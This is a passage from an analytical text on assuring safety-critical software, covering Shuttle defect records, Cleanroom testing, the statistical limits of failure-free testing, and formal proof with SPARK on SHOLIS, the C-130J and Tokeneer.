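In 1996 the magazine Fast Company reported that the last three versions of the Shuttle's software each had 420,000 lines and just one error, and writers have repeated the figure ever since. Zelkowitz and Rus give defect counts for ten releases from the late 1980s to 1999, which they label I to R. The table shows the defects that IBM and its successors found in the primary program. The last column gives the number of late defects relative to the amount of new or changed code.

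| Release | Lines changed (thousands) | Early defects | Late defects | Late defects per 1,000 changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 55.7 | 32 | 13 | 0.23 |
| J | 44.3 | 139 | 52 | 1.17 |
| K | 44.0 | 110 | 25 | 0.57 |
| L | 47.3 | 133 | 32 | 0.68 |
| M | 50.7 | 114 | 10 | 0.20 |
| N | 50.4 | 81 | 11 | 0.22 |
| O | 21.9 | 89 | 28 | 1.28 |
| P | 32.1 | 60 | 17 | 0.53 |
| Q | 57.2 | 67 | 12 | 0.21 |
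| R | not given | 61 | 9 | – |

Every release had at least 9 late defects. Release R had the fewest, but it was also the newest, so people had had the least time to find its defects. Release O had the least new code of those measured and the highest rate of late defects.

The magazine may still have been right on a narrower definition. Zelkowitz and Rus describe late problems as those found after delivery to NASA, but their counts also match a NASA measure that includes problems found up to 400 days before delivery, so some of these defects may never have reached NASA. The table also doesn't grade the defects by severity. If the magazine counted only errors found since delivery, or only serious ones, the total could have been one per version. But that total would include only errors found by then, and the programme went on finding defects in a release for years, so it can't be the number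 of defects those versions contained.

The record for serious defects is much better. Orr counts 17 severity 1 defects in all the primary software released since 1981, as do Zelkowitz and Rus, and none caused a failure in flight. Seven of the 17 were never flown, and others were in code that no mission used. By contrast, developers had corrected 2,764 errors before the first flight, and Orr estimates that about 55 of those could have killed a crew.

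### The argument over independent verification

NASA hired the independent contractor, Intermetrics, in May 1988 because of the Challenger accident. A National Research Council panel had found that IBM was verifying its own work with only some checks by NASA, and a House of Representatives committee had called for an outside check. By 1992 NASA had cut the team from 40 people to 24. The smaller team cost $3.2 million a year, out of roughly $100 million for the software as a whole, and the Shuttle Program Office planned to end its work that October.

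The Program Office argued that the software and the process had matured. IBM already had its own verification group under separate managers, NASA tested every release again, and a new document described all these checks for the first time. Officials said they would keep the contractor if money were unlimited, but it reduced risk too little to justify its cost. They also thought earlier reviewers had recommended outside checks without comparing cost and benefit.

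The National Research Council's committee disagreed, mainly because the software was still changing. The last two releases had altered 60,000 lines, far more than any before them, and included a redesign of the code that controls aborted launches. The committee also said that the developers neglected rare conditions. A NASA-sponsored study by Herbert Hecht had found that these conditions caused most of the problems discovered in late testing, and that handling them better could have prevented over two-thirds of the most severe failures. The committee quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, who had warned NASA's managers not to cut tests on the grounds that the Shuttle was no longer new. It concluded that the process was "not adequate" without the contractor, and NASA agreed to keep the contractor permanently.

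The contractor still reported to the Program Office, whose control board limited what the contractor could investigate. NASA didn't consider the routine that failed on Endeavour critical, so it was outside the contractor's remit. A decade later, Zelkowitz and Rus described a contractor that chose for itself what to investigate, perhaps because a separate NASA centre had taken over the contract in 1997.

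They also provide the evidence that both sides lacked in 1992. Of the 164 most serious issues that the contractor raised by 1999, 64 were not defects and 20 were questions about the developer's testing. The other 80 led to a correction or a plan for one, and 13 of those could have endangered a mission. At $3.2 million a year for eleven years, the contractor's work cost about $440,000 for each of the 80 issues, or $2.7 million for each of the 13. That seems reasonable when a single failure could destroy an orbiter and kill seven people.

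Zelkowitz and Rus also make a less convincing comparison, between the nine severity 1 defects that flew before NASA hired the contractor and the only one that flew afterwards, in code that never ran. The search for defects after Challenger probably contributed more to this fall than the contractor did. All seven defects on Orr's list were found before May 1988, most of them through IBM's own inspections and tests.

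### The price, and what it paid for

In the early 1990s, the flight software consisted of about 400,000 lines of primary code and 90,000 of backup. It cost $100 million a year, or about $200 per line. The releases of 1990 and 1991 changed 60,000 lines, so spending over those two years came to more than $3,000 per changed line. About $60 million a year went to the development contractors and $24 million to the laboratory that tested the software with flight hardware. The money also supported 1.4 million lines of code for building and testing the flight software, which had to be just as good as the flight software itself because a flawed simulator can hide errors.

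Few organisations could pay this, and the Shuttle had other advantages. NASA was the only customer, flew a handful of orbiters, planned missions long in advance and trained every user. So the developers knew how their software would be used far better than the Patriot's developers did, and they could rely on crews to read notes about known defects.

The requirements were less stable than outsiders often suppose. Between 1983 and 1991, NASA's releases changed more than 150,000 lines of code, and Garman complained in 1981 that real projects never finish their requirements before design begins. But only about 6 per cent of the program's core changed in each release, so most of the code that flew had flown before. Funding was generous but not secure, as the Intermetrics dispute shows. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, a presentation by the project's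 staff, reports problems with morale and staff turnover, especially from 1993 to 1998.

NASA's explanation, in the abstract *Space Shuttle Software Development and Certification*, credits disciplined processes, trusted tools, measurement, and the removal and prevention of defects. The backup program offers a rough way to separate the effect of these methods from that of circumstances, because Rockwell wrote it for the same customer and spacecraft, in the same language and from the same requirements specifications. The independent contractor recorded 459 issues that concerned only IBM's primary program and 235 that concerned only Rockwell's backup, or about 1.1 and 2.6 per thousand lines. The primary had seven Severity 1 issues and the backup had eight, although the backup was less than a quarter of the size.

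The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rockwell because the backup contained only the functions for critical phases of flight, where the contractor searched most thoroughly, and because many issues were not defects. Still, the wide gap suggests that a good customer and a large budget don't produce this record without a good process. Causal analysis is the part of that process other teams could most easily adopt. It requires no special laboratory, but teams must keep a full history of every defect and let people say which check they got wrong.

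## Cleanroom development and what failure-free testing can show

IBM's Shuttle programmers tested their code before passing it to a separate group. Harlan Mills and colleagues at IBM developed a stricter method called Cleanroom, in which programmers don't run their code at all. They check each piece by reasoning that it is correct, and a separate team then runs the program for the first time, on inputs chosen to resemble real use. In the early article *Cleanroom software engineering*, the IBM developers put preventing defects ahead of removing them, much as hardware makers keep dust out of a workshop. They also wanted to deliver each program with an estimate of how often it would fail.

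### Reasoning before running

A Cleanroom team first writes a "black box" specification, which states what the program must do in response to its inputs but not how it works inside. The developers then divide the program into parts, give each part its own specification, and check at every step that the parts together meet the specification for the whole.

Cleanroom teams check each structure in the code instead of each path through it. A program with a loop has a practically unlimited number of paths but only a few structures. A sequence of steps needs one check, that the steps have the stated effect. A choice between two branches needs two checks, one per branch. A loop needs three: that it ends, that each pass leads towards the right result, and that the result is right when it stops. Richard Linger of IBM gives an example in the *Cleanroom Pamphlet* (1995), a collection of articles from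 the Software Technology Support Center, which advised the US Air Force. His routine rearranges a queue of whole numbers so that the odd ones come first, and it needs 15 checks.

The developers do these checks by discussion in a team review. They don't write out a formal proof, so a mistake gets through if every reviewer makes it.

One IBM team compared such a review with ordinary testing on a module of a tape-drive controller. Testing took ten person-days and found seven defects. The five-person team's review took an hour and a half, or about one person-day in total, and found the same seven defects and three more. The difference in effort is large enough to be interesting, even though Linger doesn't say whether the reviewers already knew about the seven defects, and the review depends on a precise specification that also takes time to write.

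### Tests drawn from real use

The test team starts from the operational profile. In Linger's simplest example, users of a program ask for an update 32 per cent of the time, a deletion 14 per cent, a query 46 per cent and a printout 8 per cent. The testers assign the numbers 0–31 to updates, 32–45 to deletions, 46–91 to queries and 92–99 to printouts, then draw random numbers. The draw 29, 11, 47, 52, 26, 94 gives the test "update, update, query, query, update, print".

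Tests chosen this way tend to find the defects that users would encounter most often. According to Linger, fewer than 3 per cent of the defects in large systems caused nearly two-thirds of the reported failures. He dismisses coverage tests as "elaborate anecdotes of quality", because nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

The calculation is right, but safety often depends on rare events. Random tests based on ordinary Shuttle flights would almost never have included an engine failure within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition. Linger proposes writing a second profile for rarely used functions whose failure would be serious, such as the shutdown of a nuclear reactor. This works if someone has thought of the dangerous case. Johnnie Henderson, a former quality coordinator on the Shuttle software, defends the method in the same pamphlet but cites a study in which random tests covered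 only about 80 per cent of requirements.

### What the projects reported

Linger's figures for six projects are below. The defects are those found in testing, starting from the first time anyone ran the code.

| Project | Lines of code | Defects per 1,000 lines | Lines per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, tool for restructuring Cobol programs | 85,000 | 3.4 | 740 |
| NASA, satellite attitude system | 40,000 | 4.5 | 780 |
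| IBM, tool for predicting operating problems | 107,000 | 2.6 | 486 |
| IBM, tape-drive controller | 86,000 | 1.2 | Not given |
| Ericsson, operating system for telephone switches | 350,000 | 1.0 | Not given (70% above earlier work) |
| Martin Marietta, documentation system | 1,820 | 0 | Not given |

These are low rates for code that nobody had run before. But they don't count defects that testing missed, so a low rate could mean that the tests were weak. Reports from users are better evidence. Customers found seven minor defects in the Cobol tool in its first three years, and IBM reported no errors in an embedded device controller after two years at more than 300 sites.

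None of the projects had a second team build the same program by ordinary methods for comparison. NASA and Ericsson compared their productivity with that of their own earlier projects, which differed in subject, staff and difficulty. Teams whose Cleanroom projects went badly may also have been less likely to publish.

### The mortar computer at Picatinny Arsenal

The US Army's first trial of Cleanroom came closer to having a control group. The Army's software centre at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, was rewriting the software for a computer that soldiers use to aim mortars. *Experience using cleanroom software engineering* (Sherer, Kouchakdjian and Arnold, 1996) reports higher productivity, greater job satisfaction and a high return on investment. An earlier version of the article, reprinted in the 1995 pamphlet, gives the figures.

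The Cleanroom team wrote 38,155 lines in four increments. This took 86.1 staff-months, plus 10 of coaching and 6 of training. The team produced 443 lines per staff-month, or about 374 with coaching and training included, while five other projects at the centre averaged 121.

The comparison is weak. The earlier projects were mostly in other languages, including assembly, and such work at Picatinny typically included correcting and extending old programs, where it can take weeks to understand the code and change a few lines. Sherer and colleagues warn that some of the old data were unreliable. They have no defect figures for the five projects, so the trial can't show that Cleanroom reduced defects. A better control would have been a team that rewrote the same program with equally good coaching but tested its own code. Two of the three researchers also worked for the firms that supplied the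 training.

Their quality figures also need recalculating. They divide the failures found in each increment by all the code written up to then, which makes the rate fall steeply. The last two columns below use only the new code as the denominator.

| Increment | New lines | Failures | Failures per 1,000 lines, as published | Failures per 1,000 new lines | Coding errors per 1,000 new lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
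| 1 | 8,500 | 24 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 13,563 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6,516 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 9,576 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

On this count the rate falls after the first increment and then stays level. Coding errors become more frequent, but there were only 14 in all, so the rise could be chance. Most of the early failures (25 of 43) occurred because the developers had made an approved improvement to the design but nobody had updated the specification that the testers were using. The testers belonged to a different department and often worked from old documents, which is a practical drawback of separating testers from developers.

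### How long a program must run without failing

Suppose that a program fails at random, on average *r* times per hour of use. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*), which shrinks as *T* grows. A tester who wants a program this bad to have at most a chance *a* of passing needs e^(−*rT*) to be no more than *a*. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

*T* ≥ ln(1/*a*) / *r*

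If the program runs that long without failing, the tester can say with confidence 1 − *a* that its failure rate is below *r*. At 99 per cent confidence, ln(1/*a*) is about 4.6, and at 95 per cent it is about 3. The same rule works when the test counts separate engagements instead of hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 engagements | 95% | About 30,000 engagements |
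| 1 in 1,000 hours | 99% | 4,600 hours, or about 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 99% | 460,000 hours, or about 53 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 99% | 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years |

The testing in the first row is practical, since ten computers can run 30,000 simulated engagements in under eleven days if each takes five minutes. The last row is roughly what aviation authorities ask of a system whose failure would destroy an airliner. Testing to that level would take more than 50 years, even with 10,000 computers.

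The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a program with the stated failure rate, or a worse one, would have failed the test at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the program is good enough.

The rule also assumes that every test is a fresh draw from the operational profile, so running the same hundred scenarios 300 times doesn't count as 30,000 engagements. The result holds only for that profile. Suppose a mortar program gives a wrong answer when the target is far above the gun, which happens in one mission in 100,000 under the profile the testers used. There is a 74 per cent chance that none of their 30,000 missions includes this case. If the Army then fights in mountains, where one mission in 50 is like this, the failure rate will be 200 times the limit the test seemed to establish. The Patriot's operating conditions changed in a similar way when it moved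 from short stops in Europe to long stays in Saudi Arabia.

### The limits papers of 1993

Two 1993 papers examined what this means for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy that only just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing.

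Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove defects and then extend it. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six defects. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 defects to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Writing several versions of a program separately doesn't solve the problem either, because the versions may fail together and nobody can measure such rare joint failures.

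They found one exception: a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second. They concluded that for software like that, engineers must either accept a requirement low enough to test or give up trying to prove the figure by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They calculated that if an observer with no prior opinion of a program sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. The observer could give it the same chance of running for a billion more hours only after seeing a billion failure-free hours.

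A stronger initial belief in a program's reliability allows a stronger conclusion after failure-free testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief rather than the test. To conclude after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours that a program has even odds of surviving a million hours, an observer must have put the odds close to even before the test began. A good record with similar programs can't easily justify such a belief. If all we know about a method is that it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is about 92 per cent after ten successes.

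Littlewood and Strigini were especially critical of the aviation standard that later became DO-178C. It set no numerical target for software reliability because no method could reliably measure whether software met one. Instead it relied on good practice, which they thought provided far less assurance than was needed. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that it didn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

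Others later cited the paper as proof that nobody can show reliability above some fixed figure. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and faster computers had already raised it. With millions of simulated tests, however, the main doubts concern the simulator and the method of checking each answer. If a test program checks the answers against a faulty specification, more tests only add to the false confidence.

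### The probability that a program has no defects

The standards require developers to look for defects, but airworthiness rules specify a failure rate, and it isn't obvious how one leads to the other. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) asks why a stricter coverage test should turn one failure in ten million hours into one in a billion. Building on an idea of Littlewood's, he argues that the extra checks raise the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it is used, rather than establishing a failure rate.

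Perfection in this sense requires more than meeting the specification. A patrol boat alarm that sounds at exactly the specified 500 metres is correct, but it isn't perfect if that gives the crew less than the minute's warning they need. The difference matters because, in Rushby's view, wrong requirements are the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems.

A simple calculation shows how testing can support a claim of perfection. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the program is perfect, and let *f* be its chance of failing on each demand if it isn't. A perfect program always passes *n* tests, and an imperfect one passes them all with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after *n* passes is:

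*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)^*n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.001, an imperfect program would pass all 3,000 tests about 5 per cent of the time, so 3,000 passes raise the probability of perfection to 0.95. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumed values of *p* and *f*.

| Probability of perfection before testing | After 3,000 passes, if *f* = 0.001 | After 3,000 passes, if *f* = 0.0001 | Worst chance of failure on the next demand, for any *f* |
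|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1 in 2,700 |

Nobody knows *f*, and if a defect caused a failure only once in a billion demands, passing the tests would barely raise the probability of perfection. The last column gives a more cautious answer, an upper limit on the chance that the next demand fails, which the assessor can calculate without knowing *f*. If *f* were large, the program would probably have failed during the tests, and if it were tiny, the next demand would probably succeed anyway, so the worst case is a value in between. The limit still depends on *p*, and on future demands following the same profile as the tests.

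Estimating the probability that a program is perfect has the greatest advantage over estimating its failure rate when the system has a long life. A fleet that flies for ten million hours needs an extremely low failure rate to have a good chance of no failures, but a program that is perfect with probability 0.95 gives the fleet at least a 95 per cent chance of no failures however long it flies. Authorities would still have to decide whether to accept the 5 per cent chance that the program is imperfect, since an imperfect program might fail many times.

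### Adding a simple second channel

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) applies the idea to systems in which either of two parts can prevent an accident. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The station's main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is perfect, and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor.

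Multiplying the failure rates of two fallible systems can understate the chance that both fail, because a demand that causes one to fail may be difficult for the other too. But Littlewood and Rushby show that it is safe to multiply the main system's chance of failure by the probability that its simple backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. Even if an imperfect backup failed every time the main system did, the chance of both failing would be no greater than this product.

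Sizewell B's main and backup protection systems together were supposed to fail no more than once in ten million demands. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, the probability that the backup is imperfect must be at most 1 in 10,000. Experience alone could hardly justify that probability, because even after a hundred earlier backups had all proved perfect, the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule would still give about a 1 in 100 chance that the next one is imperfect.

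The assessor must also know both numbers to use the product. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each but has no idea what follows if either is wrong. If the two doubts are unrelated, the cautious estimate is about one failure in 400 demands. If a single mistake, such as a misunderstanding of the reactor, would make both wrong, the estimate is about one in 20. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, worked out more pessimistic bounds that don't require the assessor to say how the doubts are related. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference, which is easier to believe of a real device.

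The approach suits a helicopter gun with an independent switch that breaks the firing circuit at dangerous angles, because holding fire is normally safe. It is less suited to air defence, where a second channel that can veto a launch would protect friendly aircraft, but each wrong veto could let an incoming missile through. Littlewood and Rushby treat such unwanted actions by the second channel as a separate kind of failure that needs its own estimate.

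The assessor therefore needs good evidence for the starting probability. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal proof that the code meets its specification, together with strong grounds for believing that the specification captures what matters. Engineers could check how reliable such proofs are by recording how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting those figures.

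## Proving code correct: SHOLIS, the C-130J and Tokeneer

The formal proof that Littlewood and Rushby suggest is a machine-checked mathematical argument that code meets its specification for every permitted input. Tests cover only the inputs that someone runs. The helicopter code with the misread "or" passed four tests that achieved full MC/DC, but it could not be proved correct, because a proof must hold for all eight combinations of the three conditions.

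### SPARK and its contracts

British engineers have proved properties of military software since the 1990s, mainly with SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, lists the features that SPARK's designers removed, including pointers, routines that call themselves, and tasks that run at the same time. Without such features, every line has exactly one meaning, and engineers can work out how much memory the program needs before they run it. Later versions brought some features back, including a limited form of simultaneous tasks.

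The programmer gives each routine a contract. The precondition is what must be true when another part of the program calls the routine, and the postcondition is what will be true when the routine finishes. One tool works backwards through the code from the postcondition and produces verification conditions, which are logical statements that must be true for the code to meet its contract. A second tool tries to prove them automatically. An engineer proves the remaining conditions with an interactive prover, or discovers that one is false and the code is wrong. For a loop, the programmer must also supply a condition that stays true on every pass, and show separately that the loop ends.

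A team can choose how much to prove. The patrol boat's alarm, which should sound at 500 metres or less, illustrates three levels of claim:

| Claim | What the programmer must write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No run-time errors | Little beyond the code | No radar reading makes the program divide by zero or produce a number too large to store |
| Stated properties | The properties that matter most | The alarm sounds whenever the range is 500 metres or less |
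| Full functional correctness | Contracts that fix every output | The alarm sounds at 500 metres or less and at no other time, and the display shows the right range |

Code that tests for "less than 500" can satisfy the first claim, but it fails the other two because the verification condition is false at exactly 500. Correct code satisfies all three, even though 500 metres gives the crew only 24 seconds.

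### A contract for a clock

Suppose that a programmer has to convert a count of clock ticks, each a tenth of a second, into seconds. The designers expect crews to run the system for up to 12 hours, and they need the error to stay under 0.05 seconds. In simplified notation, the contract is:

```
function To_Seconds (Ticks)
   precondition:   0 ≤ Ticks ≤ 432,000
   postcondition:  |result − Ticks/10| < 0.05
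```

The routine multiplies the count by the Patriot's stored value for a tenth, 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). After substituting this product for "result", the tool must prove that Ticks × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ is less than 0.05 for every permitted count. The error grows with the count, so it is largest at the maximum of 432,000 ticks, or 43,200 seconds. The error there is 43,200 × 2⁻²⁰, about 0.041 seconds, so the contract holds and can be proved.

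The proof doesn't cover hour 100, when the error is 0.34 seconds. If the programmer raised the limit in the precondition to 15 hours, the proof would fail, because the error at 15 hours is 0.0515 seconds, more than the 0.05 allowed. The proof also doesn't show that an error of 0.05 seconds is small enough to track a Scud.

The contract would still have been useful at Dhahran. Wherever the program calls the routine, the tool must also prove that the count is at most 432,000. If the counter can run past 12 hours, that proof fails, and the programmers must either add code to handle larger counts or write down an assumption that nobody will run the system for longer. The Patriot's project office made much the same assumption, but a limit written into the code would have given reviewers a number to check.

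### SHOLIS: proof against unit testing

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) advises crews of British naval vessels on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for the helicopter and the operation, and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. The software firm Praxis wrote the program under a 1991 British defence standard that required formal methods. King and colleagues, most of whom worked at Praxis, believe SHOLIS was the first project to meet that standard.

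The program has about 27,000 lines of Ada, with another 54,000 lines describing how data flows through it and 20,000 lines of contracts and similar material. The team wrote the specification in English and in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. Engineers then wrote about 150 proofs, mostly to show that the specification was consistent and had the required safety properties. They did this largely by hand, so the proofs are not formal in the strict sense. For the code, the SPARK tools generated about 9,000 verification conditions and proved 6,800 of them automatically. About 5,900 of the conditions concerned run-time errors anywhere in the program, and the other 3,100 concerned the behavior of its most critical parts.

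The project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded 330 faults. *The Value of Verification*, an earlier paper by King and the same colleagues, breaks down the faults and the effort by phase. The last column below is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Phase | Share of all faults found | Share of all effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
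| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| System validation tests | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |

For the same effort, code proof found about twice as many faults as unit testing, and specification proof found ten times as many. The order of work affected both results. The team did the specification proofs early, when more faults remained, but finished much of the unit testing before most of the code proof, which left fewer faults for code proof to find.

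A better comparison comes from a period when two groups spent similar effort on the same specification. One group wrote proofs about it, while the other worked through it to write some 300 pages of system tests. The developers and the independent test team had already reviewed the document. The provers found 50 faults and the test writers found four. Test writers aren't mainly looking for faults in the specification, so the comparison somewhat favours proof. King and colleagues think the provers found more because they had to understand the document more deeply. In six cases the provers noticed that it specified the wrong behaviour, although the proof itself would not have revealed this.

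The team never analysed how serious the faults were. Code proof mostly found run-time errors that would occur only in unlikely circumstances, while unit and integration testing found several faults that could have appeared in realistic use. Some of these were in two small but critical calculations that involved rounding. The SPARK tools of the time could not analyse rounding precisely, so engineers had to confirm the accuracy by hand, as they would have had to for the clock contract.

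Code proof found one significant defect, a path through the program that broke a condition on which the safety proofs depended. Once the developer understood the defect, pressing a few buttons on the test installation was enough to put the system into a state it should never have reached. The paper has no data on defects in service at sea, because the Navy had not finished evaluating SHOLIS.

### The C-130J and code that had already passed

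Lockheed was designing the software for its C-130J transport aircraft when Britain's Ministry of Defence decided to buy it and asked for extensive static analysis. Static analysis means examining code without running it, either by reading it or with tools that range from simple checks to full proof. Lockheed used SPARK to help meet the request. *Case Study:C-130J Hercules Aircraft* describes operational flight programs with 200,000 lines of source code, written from requirements in tables. It labels the work "Correctness (not safety) verification", which accurately describes what proof against a specification can achieve.

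Andy German published the results of such analyses in CrossTalk, an American defence software journal, in 2003. His group at the British firm QinetiQ advised the Ministry on certifying large military aircraft. Much of the software had already been through DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. German cites the C-130J work but pools his figures across several programmes, so there is no separate defect count for that aircraft. He reports that about 1 per cent of anomalies had safety implications. The last column applies this percentage to every language, although the true share may vary.

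| Language | Lines of code per anomaly, on average | Lines per anomaly with safety implications |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6–38 | 600–3,800 |
| Pascal | 20 | 2,000 |
| Ada | 40 | 4,000 |
| SPARK | 250 | 25,000 |

At the SPARK rate, a program of 200,000 lines would still have about 800 anomalies, eight of them with safety implications. German doesn't say what counts as an anomaly, and the total probably includes many harmless discrepancies. The language may also explain only part of the result, because a team that chooses SPARK is likely to be careful in other ways.

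German found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software, although only Level A requires MC/DC. Defenders of the aviation standard have not supplied a comparison like this, and the result is unfavourable to them. It isn't conclusive, because German gives no separate figures for the two levels and Level A programs may be harder to write. But it suggests that the extra coverage testing does little to reduce the kind of anomaly that static analysis finds.

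German counts about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code in an average military aircraft. Independent analysis after development cost less than $13 million per aircraft type, or $26 a line, under 0.4 per cent of the development cost. Much of the benefit came from people reading the code in walkthroughs, which found about 60 per cent of the anomalies.

### Tokeneer and the people who searched it

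The US National Security Agency (NSA) commissioned Tokeneer to test whether a firm could write highly secure software at a reasonable cost. The system controls entry to a room of secure workstations. A user presents a smartcard and a fingerprint, and the program checks both before unlocking the door. Praxis rewrote the core of an existing demonstration system, using Z for the specification and SPARK for the code.

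*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that the core has 9,939 lines of code. Three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on the whole project, including 75 on writing and proving the core and only 10 on system testing. A separate firm, SPRE, simulated a year of use in about two weeks, with tests drawn from an operational profile. The simulation included rare events, such as someone trying to enter while the clocks were changing for winter. SPRE concluded with 90 per cent confidence that reliability exceeded 0.9999. It logged two failures within the agreed scope, both omissions from the user manual, and excluded other failures as out of scope.

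Barnes and colleagues reported that no defects had been found since delivery, but added that nobody could be sure none remained. The NSA released the Tokeneer materials in 2008, and Route Fifty's *NSA posts secrets to writing secure code* (2008) described them as showing how to "cost-effectively develop code with zero defects".

Researchers elsewhere then began to look for defects. LRI's *A Token Experiment*, which describes an attempt to break the system with automatically generated tests, reports that two bugs had been found since 2003. By 2011 the total was five, or one for every 2,000 lines, according to a paper by Janet Barnes of Praxis in the workshop proceedings edited by Bendisposto, Jones and colleagues (2011). Two were harmless and three could have weakened security. Newer SPARK tools, on their strictest settings, would have caught one of the three. Praxis would have found a second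 if it had proved the remaining security properties. The NSA had limited the time for the experiment, and Praxis fully proved only one of three such properties and part of another. A close look at the test coverage results could have revealed the third defect.

The most significant errors turned up in 3,697 lines of supporting software, which the same engineers wrote in ordinary Ada without a formal specification. This contrast with the core is better evidence for the method than the core's low error count alone, because the engineers' skill can't explain it. The comparison is imperfect, since the supporting software did a different job.

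In an exchange recorded in *Bursting the formal methods bubble* (2017), Martyn Thomas, the founder of Praxis, wrote that the NSA had found this method better than any other it had experienced. Derek Jones replied that his own searches had found only congratulatory statements by "the usual suspects". His suspicion is reasonable, because Praxis built Tokeneer to work with a simulated door and fingerprint reader, so there is no record of years of daily use. But few programs of this size have had so many specialists look for faults in them.

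### What a proof leaves out

A proof can't detect a specification error. Many of the faults found in SHOLIS's system tests began in the requirements or in their translation into Z. According to a figure cited by Barnes and colleagues, 48 per cent of requirements failures come from misunderstandings of the environment or changes in it.

Even with a perfect specification, the SPARK proofs applied to the source code and not to the machine that ran it. The SHOLIS team had to cover the remaining gaps in other ways:

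| Outside the proof | What the team faced | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The part that speeds up the code had a bug | Switched that part off |
| Memory | The compiler set aside memory during running, although the source code avoided this | Wrote a script to search the compiled code for it |
| Timing | The proofs did not show how fast the code would run | Estimated the worst case by counting statements, then measured it |
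| Hardware | The software that controls the devices had no formal specification | Stated only in general terms how it should behave |
| Top level | A full contract for the scheduler would have needed 3,000 lines or more | Proved selected safety properties |

Ada normally checks for errors such as overflow while a program runs. The SHOLIS team turned these checks off to make the program fast enough, relying on its proofs that no such error could occur. If one of those proofs was wrong, or the hardware corrupted a value, the program could continue with a bad number.

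### The cost objection

Managers in industry usually object that proof is too expensive, that few engineers know how to do it, and that the methods are immature. German's figures support the first objection. He estimates that engineers can prove about five lines of code per person-day against a mathematical specification, which is the most rigorous form of static analysis. At that rate, proving an aircraft's 500,000 safety-critical lines would take about 450 person-years. SHOLIS supports the second objection, because all four of its proof engineers already had several years' experience with formal methods.

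Praxis's engineers reply that proof can replace more expensive work. SHOLIS spent 7 per cent of its effort on proof and 25 per cent on unit testing. Ruling out run-time errors takes less work than proving full correctness because programmers need to write few extra contracts, and the tools automatically proved 84 per cent of the run-time error conditions on SHOLIS. Moy and Ledinot report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus and Dassault saved money by replacing some tests with proof, as DO-178C permits. The savings came during maintenance, when the companies had to repeat the checks after each change. Moy works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, but Ledinot works for Dassault, which had to pay for the work.

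Tokeneer's productivity is less reliable evidence, because the effort behind its 38 lines per person-day included very little testing. Praxis says testing normally takes 25 per cent of the effort on its projects, and at that level the figure would have been about 30. SHOLIS, with full testing and safety management, produced only 6 or 7 lines of Ada per person-day.

The 7 per cent for SHOLIS also leaves out the work of writing the specification in Z, which Praxis would have done anyway. Proof therefore looks practical for a team that already writes precise specifications, and much less so for one starting from vague requirements or a large body of old code. Size alone doesn't seem to rule it out, since Praxis later delivered a system with about 150,000 lines of SPARK. These figures are also out of date. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, notes that methods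 had improved since SHOLIS and points to iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, for newer evidence.

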